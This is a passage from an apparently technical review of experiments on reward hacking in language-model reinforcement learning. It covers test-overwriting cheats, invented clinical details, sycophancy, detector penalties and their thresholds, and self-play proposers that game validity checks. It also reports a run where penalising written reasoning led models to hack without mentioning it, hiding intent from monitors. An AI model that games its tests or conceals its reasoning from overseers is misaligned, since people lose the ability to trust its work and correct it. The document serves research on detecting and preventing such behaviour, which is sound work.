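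In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, including details such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, the figure was 19.8% when the eight labelled notes came from the original model and 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. Quality started at 0.651 and fell to 0.563 with the original model's notes but rose to 0.658 with envelope sampling, so the labels from envelope sampling mostly prevented harm.

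A more controlled test used trivia questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time at first, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the original model's answers, the rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% after 256 labels from envelope sampling. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimised policies exactly instead of training them, so the differences come from the choice of labels alone.

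Envelope sampling adds information about the true objective, because each label measures how good an output really is. Its theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which a designer usually cannot verify. In both experiments, labelling the trial model's outputs without favouring the rare ones also exposed the judge's error. Favouring the rare ones helped in simulations where the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts.

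## Experiments that penalise flagged cheating in coding tasks

Designers can rarely get a reliable label for every output in a training run. Coding tasks are an exception, because researchers can hold back a set of correct tests and run every answer against them. This lets them build a perfect detector of cheating, add known amounts of error to it, and measure how a penalty changes both cheating and coding skill.

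### Answers that replaced their own test

In December 2025 Wong, Engels and Nanda reported an experiment that they later extended in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 points for correctly formatted code. Because of a flaw in the verifier, an answer that included its own version of the test function replaced the real one. The prompt gave the function's name but did not mention the flaw. The researchers counted an answer as cheating if it passed its own test but failed the real ones.

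Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, it learned to cheat in every run, usually within the first 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. The trained models cheated on 79% of test problems. In another 14% of cases, they replaced the test but also solved the problem.

The researchers either gave flagged answers a conduct penalty of 3 points or discarded them, so that they had no effect on the update. They combined each method with each of five detectors and trained three models per combination. The first detector used the real tests and made no mistakes. The second and third were copies of it with random errors added, which made them 90% and 70% accurate. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the fifth was a language model acting as judge.

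| Detector | Penalising flagged answers | Discarding flagged answers | Coding skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating | Better than after training without the flaw |
| Random errors | Less cheating than with discarding, but 15% on average at 90% accuracy | More cheating | Fell further with penalties |
| Probe | 0% cheating | One run in three learned to cheat | Better than with the judge |
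| Language-model judge | Some protection | Two runs in three learned to cheat | Fell markedly with both methods |

With a perfect detector, the penalty removed the cheating, and the model programmed better than one trained without the flaw. The researchers had not expected it to program better and could not fully explain why it did. The experiment is among the clearest evidence that penalising conduct can work, although the detector relied on the same tests that define a correct answer.

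The judge classified only half of the answers correctly during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating, so it must have flagged many honest answers. This would explain why it gave some protection against cheating but also harmed coding skill.

Across all five detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged answers and one that penalised them. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. Discarding harmed learning less, leaving models 2.3 percentage points better at coding than penalties did at equal detector accuracy (uncertainty range 0.3 to 4.3). A penalty applies to a whole answer, so a false alarm also penalises the sound code in it.

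### Why discarding can fail with a perfect detector

In a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained ten models per setting for 400 steps. Even when they used a perfect detector and discarded cheating answers, four of the ten models learned to cheat.

The cause was the definition of cheating, which excluded answers that replaced the test but also solved the problem. These answers stayed in the training data with their full reward, so training reinforced the habit of replacing the test. When the model can't solve a problem, the same habit produces a cheat. Discarding the cheats did nothing to discourage this habit. In later experiments, Wong and colleagues combined discarding with a more sensitive detector, which also removed many of these borderline answers.

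Discarding flagged answers can also leave too little data. In one December run, the probe flagged more than half of all answers. Correct answers were rare on these problems, so the few cheats the probe missed strongly influenced each update, and cheating spread within a few steps.

### Why a penalty of 3 points was too small

One of the December runs failed even though it used a penalty and a detector that was 90% accurate. An undetected cheat earned 3.5 points. A flagged cheat lost 3 points and kept 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer. The average reward for cheating was therefore

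0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

The training method compares 16 answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On hard problems, nearly all honest answers were wrong and earned 0.5, so cheating scored higher. A few undetected cheats appeared at around step 50, and by step 100 about a fifth of all answers were cheats, even though the detector stayed accurate throughout.

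To make cheating worth less than an honest wrong answer, the penalty p has to satisfy

3.5 − 0.9p < 0.5

which gives p > 3/0.9, or about 3.33. The researchers had set it at 3.0, equal to the reward for passing the tests. That only takes back what a cheat has gained, so a caught cheat does no worse than an honest failure and an uncaught one does much better. The researchers suggested a penalty of 4, which would bring the average for cheating down to −0.1, but they warned that a larger penalty would also do more harm when it fell on honest answers.

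False alarms raise the threshold further. This detector also flagged 10% of honest answers, so an honest wrong answer earned 0.5 − 0.1p on average, and the penalty has to exceed 3.75 to make cheating worth less than that. More generally, suppose the detector flags cheats at rate d and honest answers at rate f, and the model solves a problem with probability s when it tries. An honest attempt then earns 0.5 + 3s − pf on average and a cheat earns 3.5 − pd, so honest attempts earn more when

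p(d − f) > 3(1 − s)

As with the robot's covered lens, a penalty can work only if d exceeds f. This case adds s, the model's chance of solving the problem.

| Detector with random errors | Solve rate above which honest attempts earn more, if p = 3 | Penalty needed if the model never solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100% accurate | 0% | More than 3 |
| 90% accurate | 20% | More than 3.75 |
| 70% accurate | 60% | More than 7.5 |
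| 50% accurate | None | No penalty is enough |

The same penalty can be large enough for some problems and too small for others. Wong and colleagues estimate that the model could solve about 35% of problems by the time cheating usually spread. With the 90% detector, an honest attempt then earned about 1.25 points on average, compared with 0.8 for cheating. But cheating still earned more on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time.

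Easier problems should therefore reduce cheating, and they did in the follow-up. The model initially solved 20% of the standard problems, and every run without a detector learned to cheat on them. On an easier set, of which the model initially solved 49%, 60% of the runs without a detector learned to cheat, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. When Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the runs on the easier set, the amount of cheating changed little.

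### Detectors that had not been shown the flaw

In the follow-up, Wong and colleagues applied the penalty using realistic detectors, either a probe or a language-model judge, and the models still learned to cheat in most runs. With the probe, the models also ended up slightly worse at coding than before training.

These detectors were given less information than the ones in December. The earlier probe was trained on examples of cheating with this flaw and two similar ones, and the earlier judge's instructions mentioned replaced tests. In the follow-up, the probe was trained on other datasets, and the judge received only a general description of cheating. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on outputs from three runs in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated those runs with a penalty based on this probe, the penalty prevented any outbreak of cheating, and it also suppressed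 cheating in seven new runs. They tested this probe only on a somewhat easier set of problems, so its results are not exactly comparable with the other probe's.

The failure was partly due to the size of the penalty. Before training, the judge caught 67% of cheats and flagged 3.5% of honest answers. By the formula above, a penalty of 3 points would favour honest attempts only on problems that the model solved more than 36% of the time. But the formula gives a higher threshold of 60% for a simulated detector with 70% accuracy, and that detector suppressed cheating at least as well as the judge.

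The simulated detector's mistakes were random, so they had no pattern for training to exploit. The probe and the judge made mistakes that depended on the content of the answer, and some runs drifted towards outputs that the detector misjudged. Accuracy before training therefore didn't predict how well a judge would perform. Before training, the judge GLM 5.1 was 85% accurate and the standard judge, Qwen3 235B, was 86% accurate, but models trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

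Wong and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty. Halving it to 1.5 points did not reduce cheating. Even with perfect detection, a cheat would still have earned 2 points, four times as much as an honest wrong answer. Doubling the original penalty to 6 points suppressed cheating more effectively, but when the deduction also rose with the detector's score, so that most answers lost points, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty. The robot similarly stayed idle when a large penalty and false alarms made that its best policy.

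Wong and colleagues tested improvements based on these findings on two further tasks. They used more sensitive detectors, easier problems and a more capable judge, and when the detector was a probe, they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. In the first task, the model answered medical questions and earned half the usual reward for endorsing a patient's wrong suggestion. The improved judge cut this behaviour by 23 percentage points, to the level seen after training without that incentive, with no loss of skill. In the second, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by adding invented facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86 points, and the probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented facts in its own training data, but it caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged.

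### Countdown-Code and its contaminated examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task in which both the proxy reward and the true reward could be measured exactly. In the game of Countdown, a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives and returns two files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned answer passes the returned test. The true reward is 1 if the answer is correct for the original numbers and target. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward without a correct answer by changing the numbers, the target or the test.

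Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on the proxy reward learned to cheat. The researchers then took the common approach of first training models to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the returned test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being prompted to cheat.

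After this preparation the models still almost never cheated, but some soon began to during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat when trained directly, now cheated in 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Its true reward fell as it cheated more, so it was losing a skill it already had. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and Qwen3-4B's cheating rate stayed below 20%.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of the share of cheating examples while holding the amount of data fixed. They prepared three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Larger shares led to earlier cheating in all three models. In Qwen2.5-3B, one of the three, cheating levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at about 45% to 52% with the larger shares.

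The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which was first trained on contaminated examples, nearly always changed the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. A designer who wrote a detector after seeing only one of these models might miss the other's method.

### Small penalties that worked

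Khalifa and colleagues then tried to stop Qwen2.5-7B from cheating after its contaminated preparation. With a penalty p, the reward became

- correct answer: 1
- cheating: 1 − p
- failed test: 0

The penalties tested were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the true reward recovered and kept rising. This happened even though all three were too small by the standard of the Qwen3-4B experiment. Even with the largest penalty, a cheat received a reward of 0.25, compared with zero for an honest wrong answer.

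The model's skill probably made the difference. If a model solves a share s of problems honestly and the penalty is p, an honest attempt earns s on average and beats cheating when s exceeds 1 − p. In a run without contaminated examples, the same model learned to solve about 78% of problems. At that level, honest attempts earn slightly more than cheating with a penalty of 0.25, and about three times as much with a penalty of 0.75. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, started out solving only a fifth of its problems. The penalised reward in Countdown-Code was still misspecified, because cheating remained the best choice on any problem the model could not solve. This may explain some of the cheating that persisted.

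The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests and had another language model look for answers that merely reproduced the expected results. Among answers to HumanEval problems that passed the visible tests, 38% were cheats after training without a penalty and 15% after training with the largest penalty. On harder LeetCode problems, the shares were 14% and 3%. The original model had cheated on HumanEval 3% of the time, so the penalty prevented most of the increase.

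### What the detector contributed

In Countdown-Code, a wrong answer can pass only if the model changes the files beyond filling in the blank. A program can find such changes by comparing the returned files with the originals. The designer doesn't need to check the arithmetic separately, because the original test does that when the rest of the files are unchanged.

The file comparison therefore provides the information that the proxy reward lacks. It differs slightly from Khalifa and colleagues' penalty because it would also flag correct answers that came with needless edits to the test. Penalising those answers would do little harm and might discourage the habit that undermined discarding in the Qwen3-4B experiment.

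A designer with the original files could also fix the flaw without a penalty by running the original test on the original numbers and ignoring any changes. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping test files read-only as well as penalising changes to them. The penalty is more useful when a model has a legitimate reason to edit some tests, as programmers often do, but comparing the files with the originals would then separate cheating from honest work less cleanly.

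Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested what happens in Countdown-Code when the detector has only part of this information. They trained Qwen3-8B with a detector that recognised only one kind of cheating. The penalty eliminated that kind, but a different kind then appeared in about 26% of answers, and a designer who relied on the detector would have seen no cheating. The outcome was similar whatever the size of the penalty, as expected for cheating that the detector never flags.

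In six smaller tasks with similarly limited detectors, penalising and discarding both left high rates of undetected cheating. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties fail this way and did not measure how common such failures are in practice.

One proposed method uses the detector's verdict without changing the reward. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Flagged answers update only the first set, other answers update both, and the designer deletes the first set after training. The model goes on cheating in the detectable way during training, so it has less to gain from finding other ways. After the deletion, the model cheated in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and its solve rate had risen from 60% to 79%. But deleting the parameters can also remove useful skills, and the method fails if what the model learns from detected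 cheating doesn't extend to undetected kinds.

### Filtering examples and changing prompts

Khalifa and colleagues compared the penalty with three other remedies for Qwen2.5-7B. The first was to remove all cheating examples before the model could imitate them. The second was to tell the model in the prompt not to change the test, in milder or stricter wording. The third was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it may exploit the reward, then omits that permission when the model is used.

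| Remedy | Cheating | True reward | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising | A detector throughout training |
| Filtered examples | Near 0% | About 0.78, the highest | An exact check of each example, once |
| Milder prohibition | Below 20% | About 0.4 | A description of forbidden changes |
| Stricter prohibition | Below 20% | Fell to 0 | A description of forbidden changes |
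| Inoculation prompting | Near 0% without the instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered | A description of the flaw |

Filtering gave the best result because it stopped the model from learning to cheat. Checking a fixed set of examples once also takes less work than checking every answer in a long training run. Filtering would not have helped the two models that learned to cheat without any examples, or Qwen3-4B in the earlier experiment. The prohibitions reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, but the stricter prohibition left a model that solved no tasks. A low cheating rate is therefore a poor measure of success unless the designer also measures the true objective.

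The results for inoculation prompting varied more between experiments. In Countdown-Code, the model cheated almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. In the December experiment with Qwen3-4B, once the researchers removed the instruction, the model cheated little in some runs and nearly every time in others. The instruction that gave the best protection described the flaw explicitly, but it also harmed coding skill the most. A designer who can describe a flaw that precisely may be able to fix it instead.

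Ward and colleagues' results suggest that skill can suffer because a model that cheats on every training problem gets little practice at solving them. When cheating was possible on every prompt, inoculation prompting reduced it without eliminating it, and the model improved less at the real task than with their own method. They then restored that practice by changing half the prompts so that cheating earned no reward, and inoculation prompting matched their method on both measures. Anthropic has also studied inoculation prompting as a way to keep learned cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour.

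A distance penalty can also reduce cheating without a detector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt's words, leaving its answers unrestricted. Cheating stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was as good or better. The paper's analysis suggests that learning to cheat depends on a change in how the model represents the task, which this penalty limits. Like other distance penalties, it relies on a sound reference model. The Countdown-Code models trained on contaminated examples would therefore be a harder test, because they had learned to cheat before reinforcement learning began.

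## Experiments in which the agent generates its own training data

In the coding experiments, the models worked on problems that researchers had chosen and checked. In self-play training, a proposer writes the tasks and a solver attempts them. Both learn from the results, and often a single model plays both roles. This gives the solver a steady supply of practice, but the tasks can now be faulty as well as the answers.

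Designers want tasks that challenge the solver, so they often reward the proposer for difficulty, measured by how often the solver fails. But the solver also fails when a problem has no solution or comes with a wrong answer key, and failure rate alone doesn't distinguish such a problem from a very hard one. The proposer can therefore earn a high reward for tasks from which the solver learns nothing or learns something false.

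### Impossible mazes

Researchers saw this fault earlier in generated game levels. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to design mazes for an agent. When they rewarded the adversary for the agent's failure, it built unsolvable mazes.

Their own method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes. PAIRED rewards the adversary for regret, measured as the antagonist's score minus the first agent's score. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

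| Maze | Antagonist's score | Agent's score | Adversary's reward if paid for failure | Adversary's reward if paid for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded for the agent's failure does best with the impossible maze. If it is rewarded for regret instead, it gains nothing from that maze and does best with the hard but solvable one. Dennis and colleagues achieved this by changing the objective rather than adding a penalty for impossible mazes. A penalty would have required a detector, such as a program that searches each maze for a path to the goal. Regret doesn't require one because the antagonist's score shows whether a better result was possible.

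However, true regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, which nobody knows. If both the agent and the antagonist fail at a solvable maze, the measured gap between them is zero and the maze looks impossible. Later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own results. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) reports that these estimates followed the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

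Rutherford and colleagues chose levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, instead of by estimated regret. This score is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves and highest at p = 0.5. It worked better than the regret estimates in several tasks, including mazes. But a level whose outcome depends on a coin toss would also get the highest score.

### Software bugs and their validity checks

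*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used self-play to teach a 32-billion-parameter language model to repair software. As proposer, the model receives a working program and inserts a bug. It also submits a script that runs the program's tests and a change that weakens the tests so they miss the bug. As solver, it sees which tests were weakened and must make the original versions pass.

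A program checks every bug before the solver sees it. The main requirements are:

- Enough tests pass on the original program.
- The bug changes enough files and makes enough of those tests fail.
- Weakening the tests hides at least some of the failures.
- Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass, so every change contributes to the bug.

Because the tests pass on the original program, every accepted bug has at least one known repair. The designers also closed two loopholes for the solver by restoring the original test files before grading and deleting the version history that contained the correct code.

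The solver attempts each bug about eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

- −1 if the bug fails a check
- −α if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

Wei and colleagues set α at 0.8. With eight repair attempts per bug, the highest possible reward for a bug is 1 − 1.8/8 = 0.775, given when exactly one attempt repairs it. The reward is 0.1 if half the attempts repair the bug and −0.8 if none do.

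This formula does not depend on why an attempt succeeded. A sound, difficult bug that one attempt repairs earns 0.775, the same as a faulty bug whose test passes one attempt by luck. The penalty at s = 0 has the same weakness, since it applies equally to an unsolvable task and to a sound one that is still too hard for the solver.

The average reward for a bug with true solve rate p, over eight attempts, works out as

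R(p) = 1 − (1 + α)[p + (1 − p)⁸]

The average reward for a valid bug is highest when its solve rate p is about 0.26 (Wei and colleagues give about 0.2). Raising α lowers that average but doesn't change the best solve rate, because α scales all the terms that depend on p equally. A separate, larger penalty for unsolved bugs would raise the best solve rate, but a proposer that could make a test pass at random could match the new rate.

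Over 150 training steps, the model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on a harder set. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

### How a proposer could still cheat

Wei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable proposer could pass checks like these and leave the solver nothing useful to learn. Its simplest strategy is a test that passes at random with the most profitable probability. They then consider a series of repairs:

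1. The designer forbids random tests. The proposer computes the verdict from the text of the solver's code, so that the same code always gets the same result but different attempts get different ones.
2. The designer requires the original program to pass. The proposer adds an exception for the original program.
3. The designer prevents any change to the tests. The proposer puts the random failure in the program itself and makes the whole program too obscure for the solver to find it.

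The checks establish that a repair exists, but they do not establish that better attempts are more likely to pass. Against the first two tricks, a solver would not succeed more often by becoming more skilled.

A proposer could also write valid tasks that are too narrow. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits as the solver improves. Every problem has a correct answer and the right difficulty, but the solver practises only long multiplication.

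These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that a proposer without information about its training set-up might never find them. They recommend basing tasks on many real programs, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and stopping self-play before the proposer finds its best strategy. Keeping the proposer close to its original instructions resembles a distance penalty, because both rely on the starting behaviour being sound.

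### Penalties for invalid questions

*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its material from the web. The proposer reads a page and writes a question and its answer, and the solver must answer without seeing the page. If the question is malformed or impossible to verify under a set of fixed rules, the proposer loses 0.1 points. Otherwise its reward depends on p(1 − p), the quantity that Rutherford and colleagues used. The table applies this formula and those of two other systems to eight attempts. R-Zero has no outside source of material, and SPICE draws on a fixed collection of documents.

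| Result | Self-Play SWE-RL | R-Zero | WIST and SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task fails the validity check | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| No attempt succeeds | −0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| One attempt succeeds | 0.775 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Four attempts succeed | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| All attempts succeed | −0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |

In WIST, the proposer writes the answer key, and rules about form cannot ensure that it is correct. Suppose the solver makes a common mistake in half of its attempts, and the answer key contains the same mistake. The question then earns the full point, and training rewards the solver for wrong answers. The score does not reveal the error, as with any verifier that accepts wrong answers. The proposer works from a web page, which makes such errors less likely if the page is accurate.

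*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing an email. The proposer writes a request and a hint. Its reward, Hint-δ, measures how much less likely the solver's unaided answer becomes once the solver has read the hint. A misleading hint could also make that answer less likely, so a high reward does not show that the hint helped.

G-Zero has three penalties. A hint loses 0.03 points for every 100 characters beyond the first 200. A request loses points equal to the share of the batch that closely resembles it, so it loses 0.25 if that share is a quarter. Output that lacks a request or a hint receives −1. These penalties are large compared with the average Hint-δ in the pairs kept for training, which was about 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the kind of request.

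Huang and colleagues handled the length of the solver's answer without a penalty, by averaging Hint-δ over the words of the answer instead of adding it up. The proposer therefore could not gain simply by asking for something long.

### A gate controlled by outside software

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, use self-play to teach a model to turn practical problems, such as scheduling deliveries, into equations. In their system, OPT-Zero, the proposer writes a story, a set of equations and a program that solves them. Its reward is a product:

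R = validity × correctness × structure

Validity is 1 if established optimisation software can solve the equations and 0 if they have no solution or no finite optimum. Correctness is 1 if the proposer's own program gets the same result as the software, and 0.3 otherwise. Structure is a score between 0.2 and 1 for features such as constraints that share variables. Because the terms are multiplied together, the reward is zero for any invalid problem, however elaborate, and positive for any valid one.

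This gate relies on software that the proposer cannot change, but the software checks only the equations, and the solver is given only the story. If the story leaves out a constraint, the equations can be solvable and still give the wrong answer to the story. Jiang and colleagues tell the proposer to include every number in the story, and they discard problems that no attempt solves. A faulty problem would still stay in the data and count as hard if one attempt in eight matched the equations' answer by luck, and half of the solver's training problems come from the hard group.

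Giving invalid output a reward of −1 instead of 0 can make little difference in OPT-Zero and G-Zero, because both subtract the group's average reward from each output's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. If six outputs in a group earn 1 and two are invalid, the invalid ones end up 1.73 standard deviations below average whether they earn 0 or −1.

When the valid rewards differ, a large penalty can hide those differences. Suppose seven hints in G-Zero earn between 0.02 and 0.08 points, evenly spaced, and an eighth output is malformed. If the malformed output earns 0, the best hint ends up 2.4 standard deviations above the worst. If it earns −1, that gap shrinks to about 0.17, and training reinforces all seven hints almost equally, while discouraging the malformed output only about 50% more strongly than when it earns 0. This loss of contrast between hints should fade as malformed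 outputs become rare.

### Tests of the proposer's reward

None of these four studies reports a run that removes only the penalty for invalid tasks. The table gives the nearest comparisons.

| System | Change to the system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Play SWE-RL | Every valid bug earns 1, whatever its solve rate | Almost no loss |
| OPT-Zero | Every valid problem with a correct program earns 1, and all else earns 0 | Average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.7% |
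| WIST | Most filtering of web pages removed | Average score fell by 0.5 to 1.7 points |
| G-Zero | Solver trained on all answer pairs, not only those with below-median Hint-δ | Average score fell from 35.0% to 34.7% |

The first result suggests that rewarding difficulty contributed little in Self-Play SWE-RL. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy solve rate gives the proposer too little information about how to write a better bug. The proposer's instructions had a clearer effect. When instructed only to produce a bug, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less than when the proposer had to remove substantial pieces of code.

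OPT-Zero benefited more from a detailed reward. Accuracy was 75.1% without training the proposer. Rewarding only valid problems with correct programs added 1.6 points, and the full reward added another 4.9. About a third of the 4.9-point gain comes from four problems in a 42-problem benchmark, which has the same weight in the average as benchmarks with hundreds of problems.

WIST did better than SPICE with three of the four models in the main comparison, but the two systems use the same penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the difference. R-Zero has a larger penalty and did worse than WIST with all four models, but it also differs from WIST in its source of questions and training method.

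A validity check usually keeps invalid tasks out of the solver's training and lowers the proposer's reward for writing them. To find out whether this penalty adds anything to exclusion, researchers would have to remove it by leaving invalid tasks out of the proposer's update as well as the solver's training.

### Specifications that rule nothing out

A formal specification defines what counts as a correct program more precisely than a proposer's tests do. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier proves that a program meets its specification, but every program meets the specification "ensures true", which requires nothing.

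The reward has four parts. The model earns 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if the verifier accepts it, and up to 0.50 for ruling out wrong results. An empty specification would earn 0.50 from the first three parts, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. A model that often fails verification could learn to write empty specifications.

Huang and colleagues give such specifications a reward of zero, which removes their advantage over a failed attempt. This rule covers only specifications detected as empty. For a program that finds the largest number in an array, the model could specify that the result is at least −1. This specification is true and not quite empty, but it would allow almost any wrong answer.

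The last part of the reward addresses such weak specifications. Before training, the researchers run each program on sample inputs, which provides information that the verifier's verdict lacks, and a language model proposes wrong outputs. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the correct output is 5 and the wrong ones include 3, 14 and 100. The model being trained earns credit for the share of wrong outputs that its specification rejects. A specification requiring only that the output be at least −1 rejects none of these and earns no credit.

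In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, specifications from the full method rejected 22.2% of the wrong results, compared with 19.1% without this part of the reward. Removing the verification requirement instead raised the share to 29.4%, but the verifier accepted fewer specifications than before reinforcement learning. A specification that no program can meet would reject every wrong result, so the score is useful only together with verification. The researchers did not test the method without the rule against empty specifications.

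### Rewarding the effect on the solver

Two valid tasks with the same solve rate can differ greatly in what they teach. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward based on how a task would change the solver. For a proposed task with a verified solution, the program calculates the gradient g, which gives the direction in which training on that solution would move the solver's parameters. It calculates the same thing for a set of reference problems, giving g_ref. A small training step of size η on the task then improves performance on the reference problems by about

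η × (g · g_ref)

This product also grows with the magnitude of g, so the reward uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients instead. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The researchers compared this reward with a standard difficulty reward, 1 − s, by training a 7-billion-parameter model on coding tasks with each. Their reference set was 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions. Both rewards applied only to tasks that some but not all attempts solved. All other tasks received the same fixed penalty in both cases, so the comparison does not show the effect of that penalty.

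| Proposer's reward | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's reward) | 55.0% | 48.0% | 1 |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% | 3 |
| Effect on the solver | 58.4% | 50.4% | 3 |

Rewarding difficulty helped slightly in coding and not at all in mathematics, which fits the weak effect of solve rates in Self-Play SWE-RL. The new reward did better on all eight benchmarks, although its mathematics results varied between runs by about as much as the average gain. Unlike the difficulty reward, it also drew on 32 correct solutions to the kind of problem the designers wanted the solver to learn.

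The new reward also had a loophole in an experiment with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one based on it. The reference was the gradient from the old proof, and the surest way to match it was to repeat the theorem. By round 75, near-copies made up 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward, and many changed only the names. Under the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by round 40.

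The researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty factor equal to 1 minus the share of symbols the two theorems had in common. An exact copy earned nothing, and a theorem with 80% overlap kept a fifth of its reward. This suppressed the copying. In one run of each method, the solver proved as many theorems with the novelty factor as under the difficulty reward, and used 40% less computing time. The coding experiment had not needed a novelty factor because its proposer never saw the reference problems.

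## Reports from laboratory training runs and released models

None of the self-play studies isolated the effect of a penalty, but Google accidentally came close. In October 2026 the company disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had also been applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to check it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

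### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

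If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that caught only the openly discussed hacks would have recorded a 10% drop even though the total had risen.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and the penalty is 0.8. If the penalty applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, a mentioned shortcut earns 0.2 and an unmentioned one still earns 1. Training then reinforces whichever shortcuts happen to go unmentioned, even if the model never plans to conceal them, and a larger penalty would not change that. If the penalty instead applies whenever the finished solution contains a shortcut, both kinds earn 0.2, which is less than an honest attempt earns.

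Google also did a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly level in that run, which supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking. The evidence about the penalty's effect on hacking itself is weaker, because hacking might have increased without the penalty too.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) similarly reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intent.

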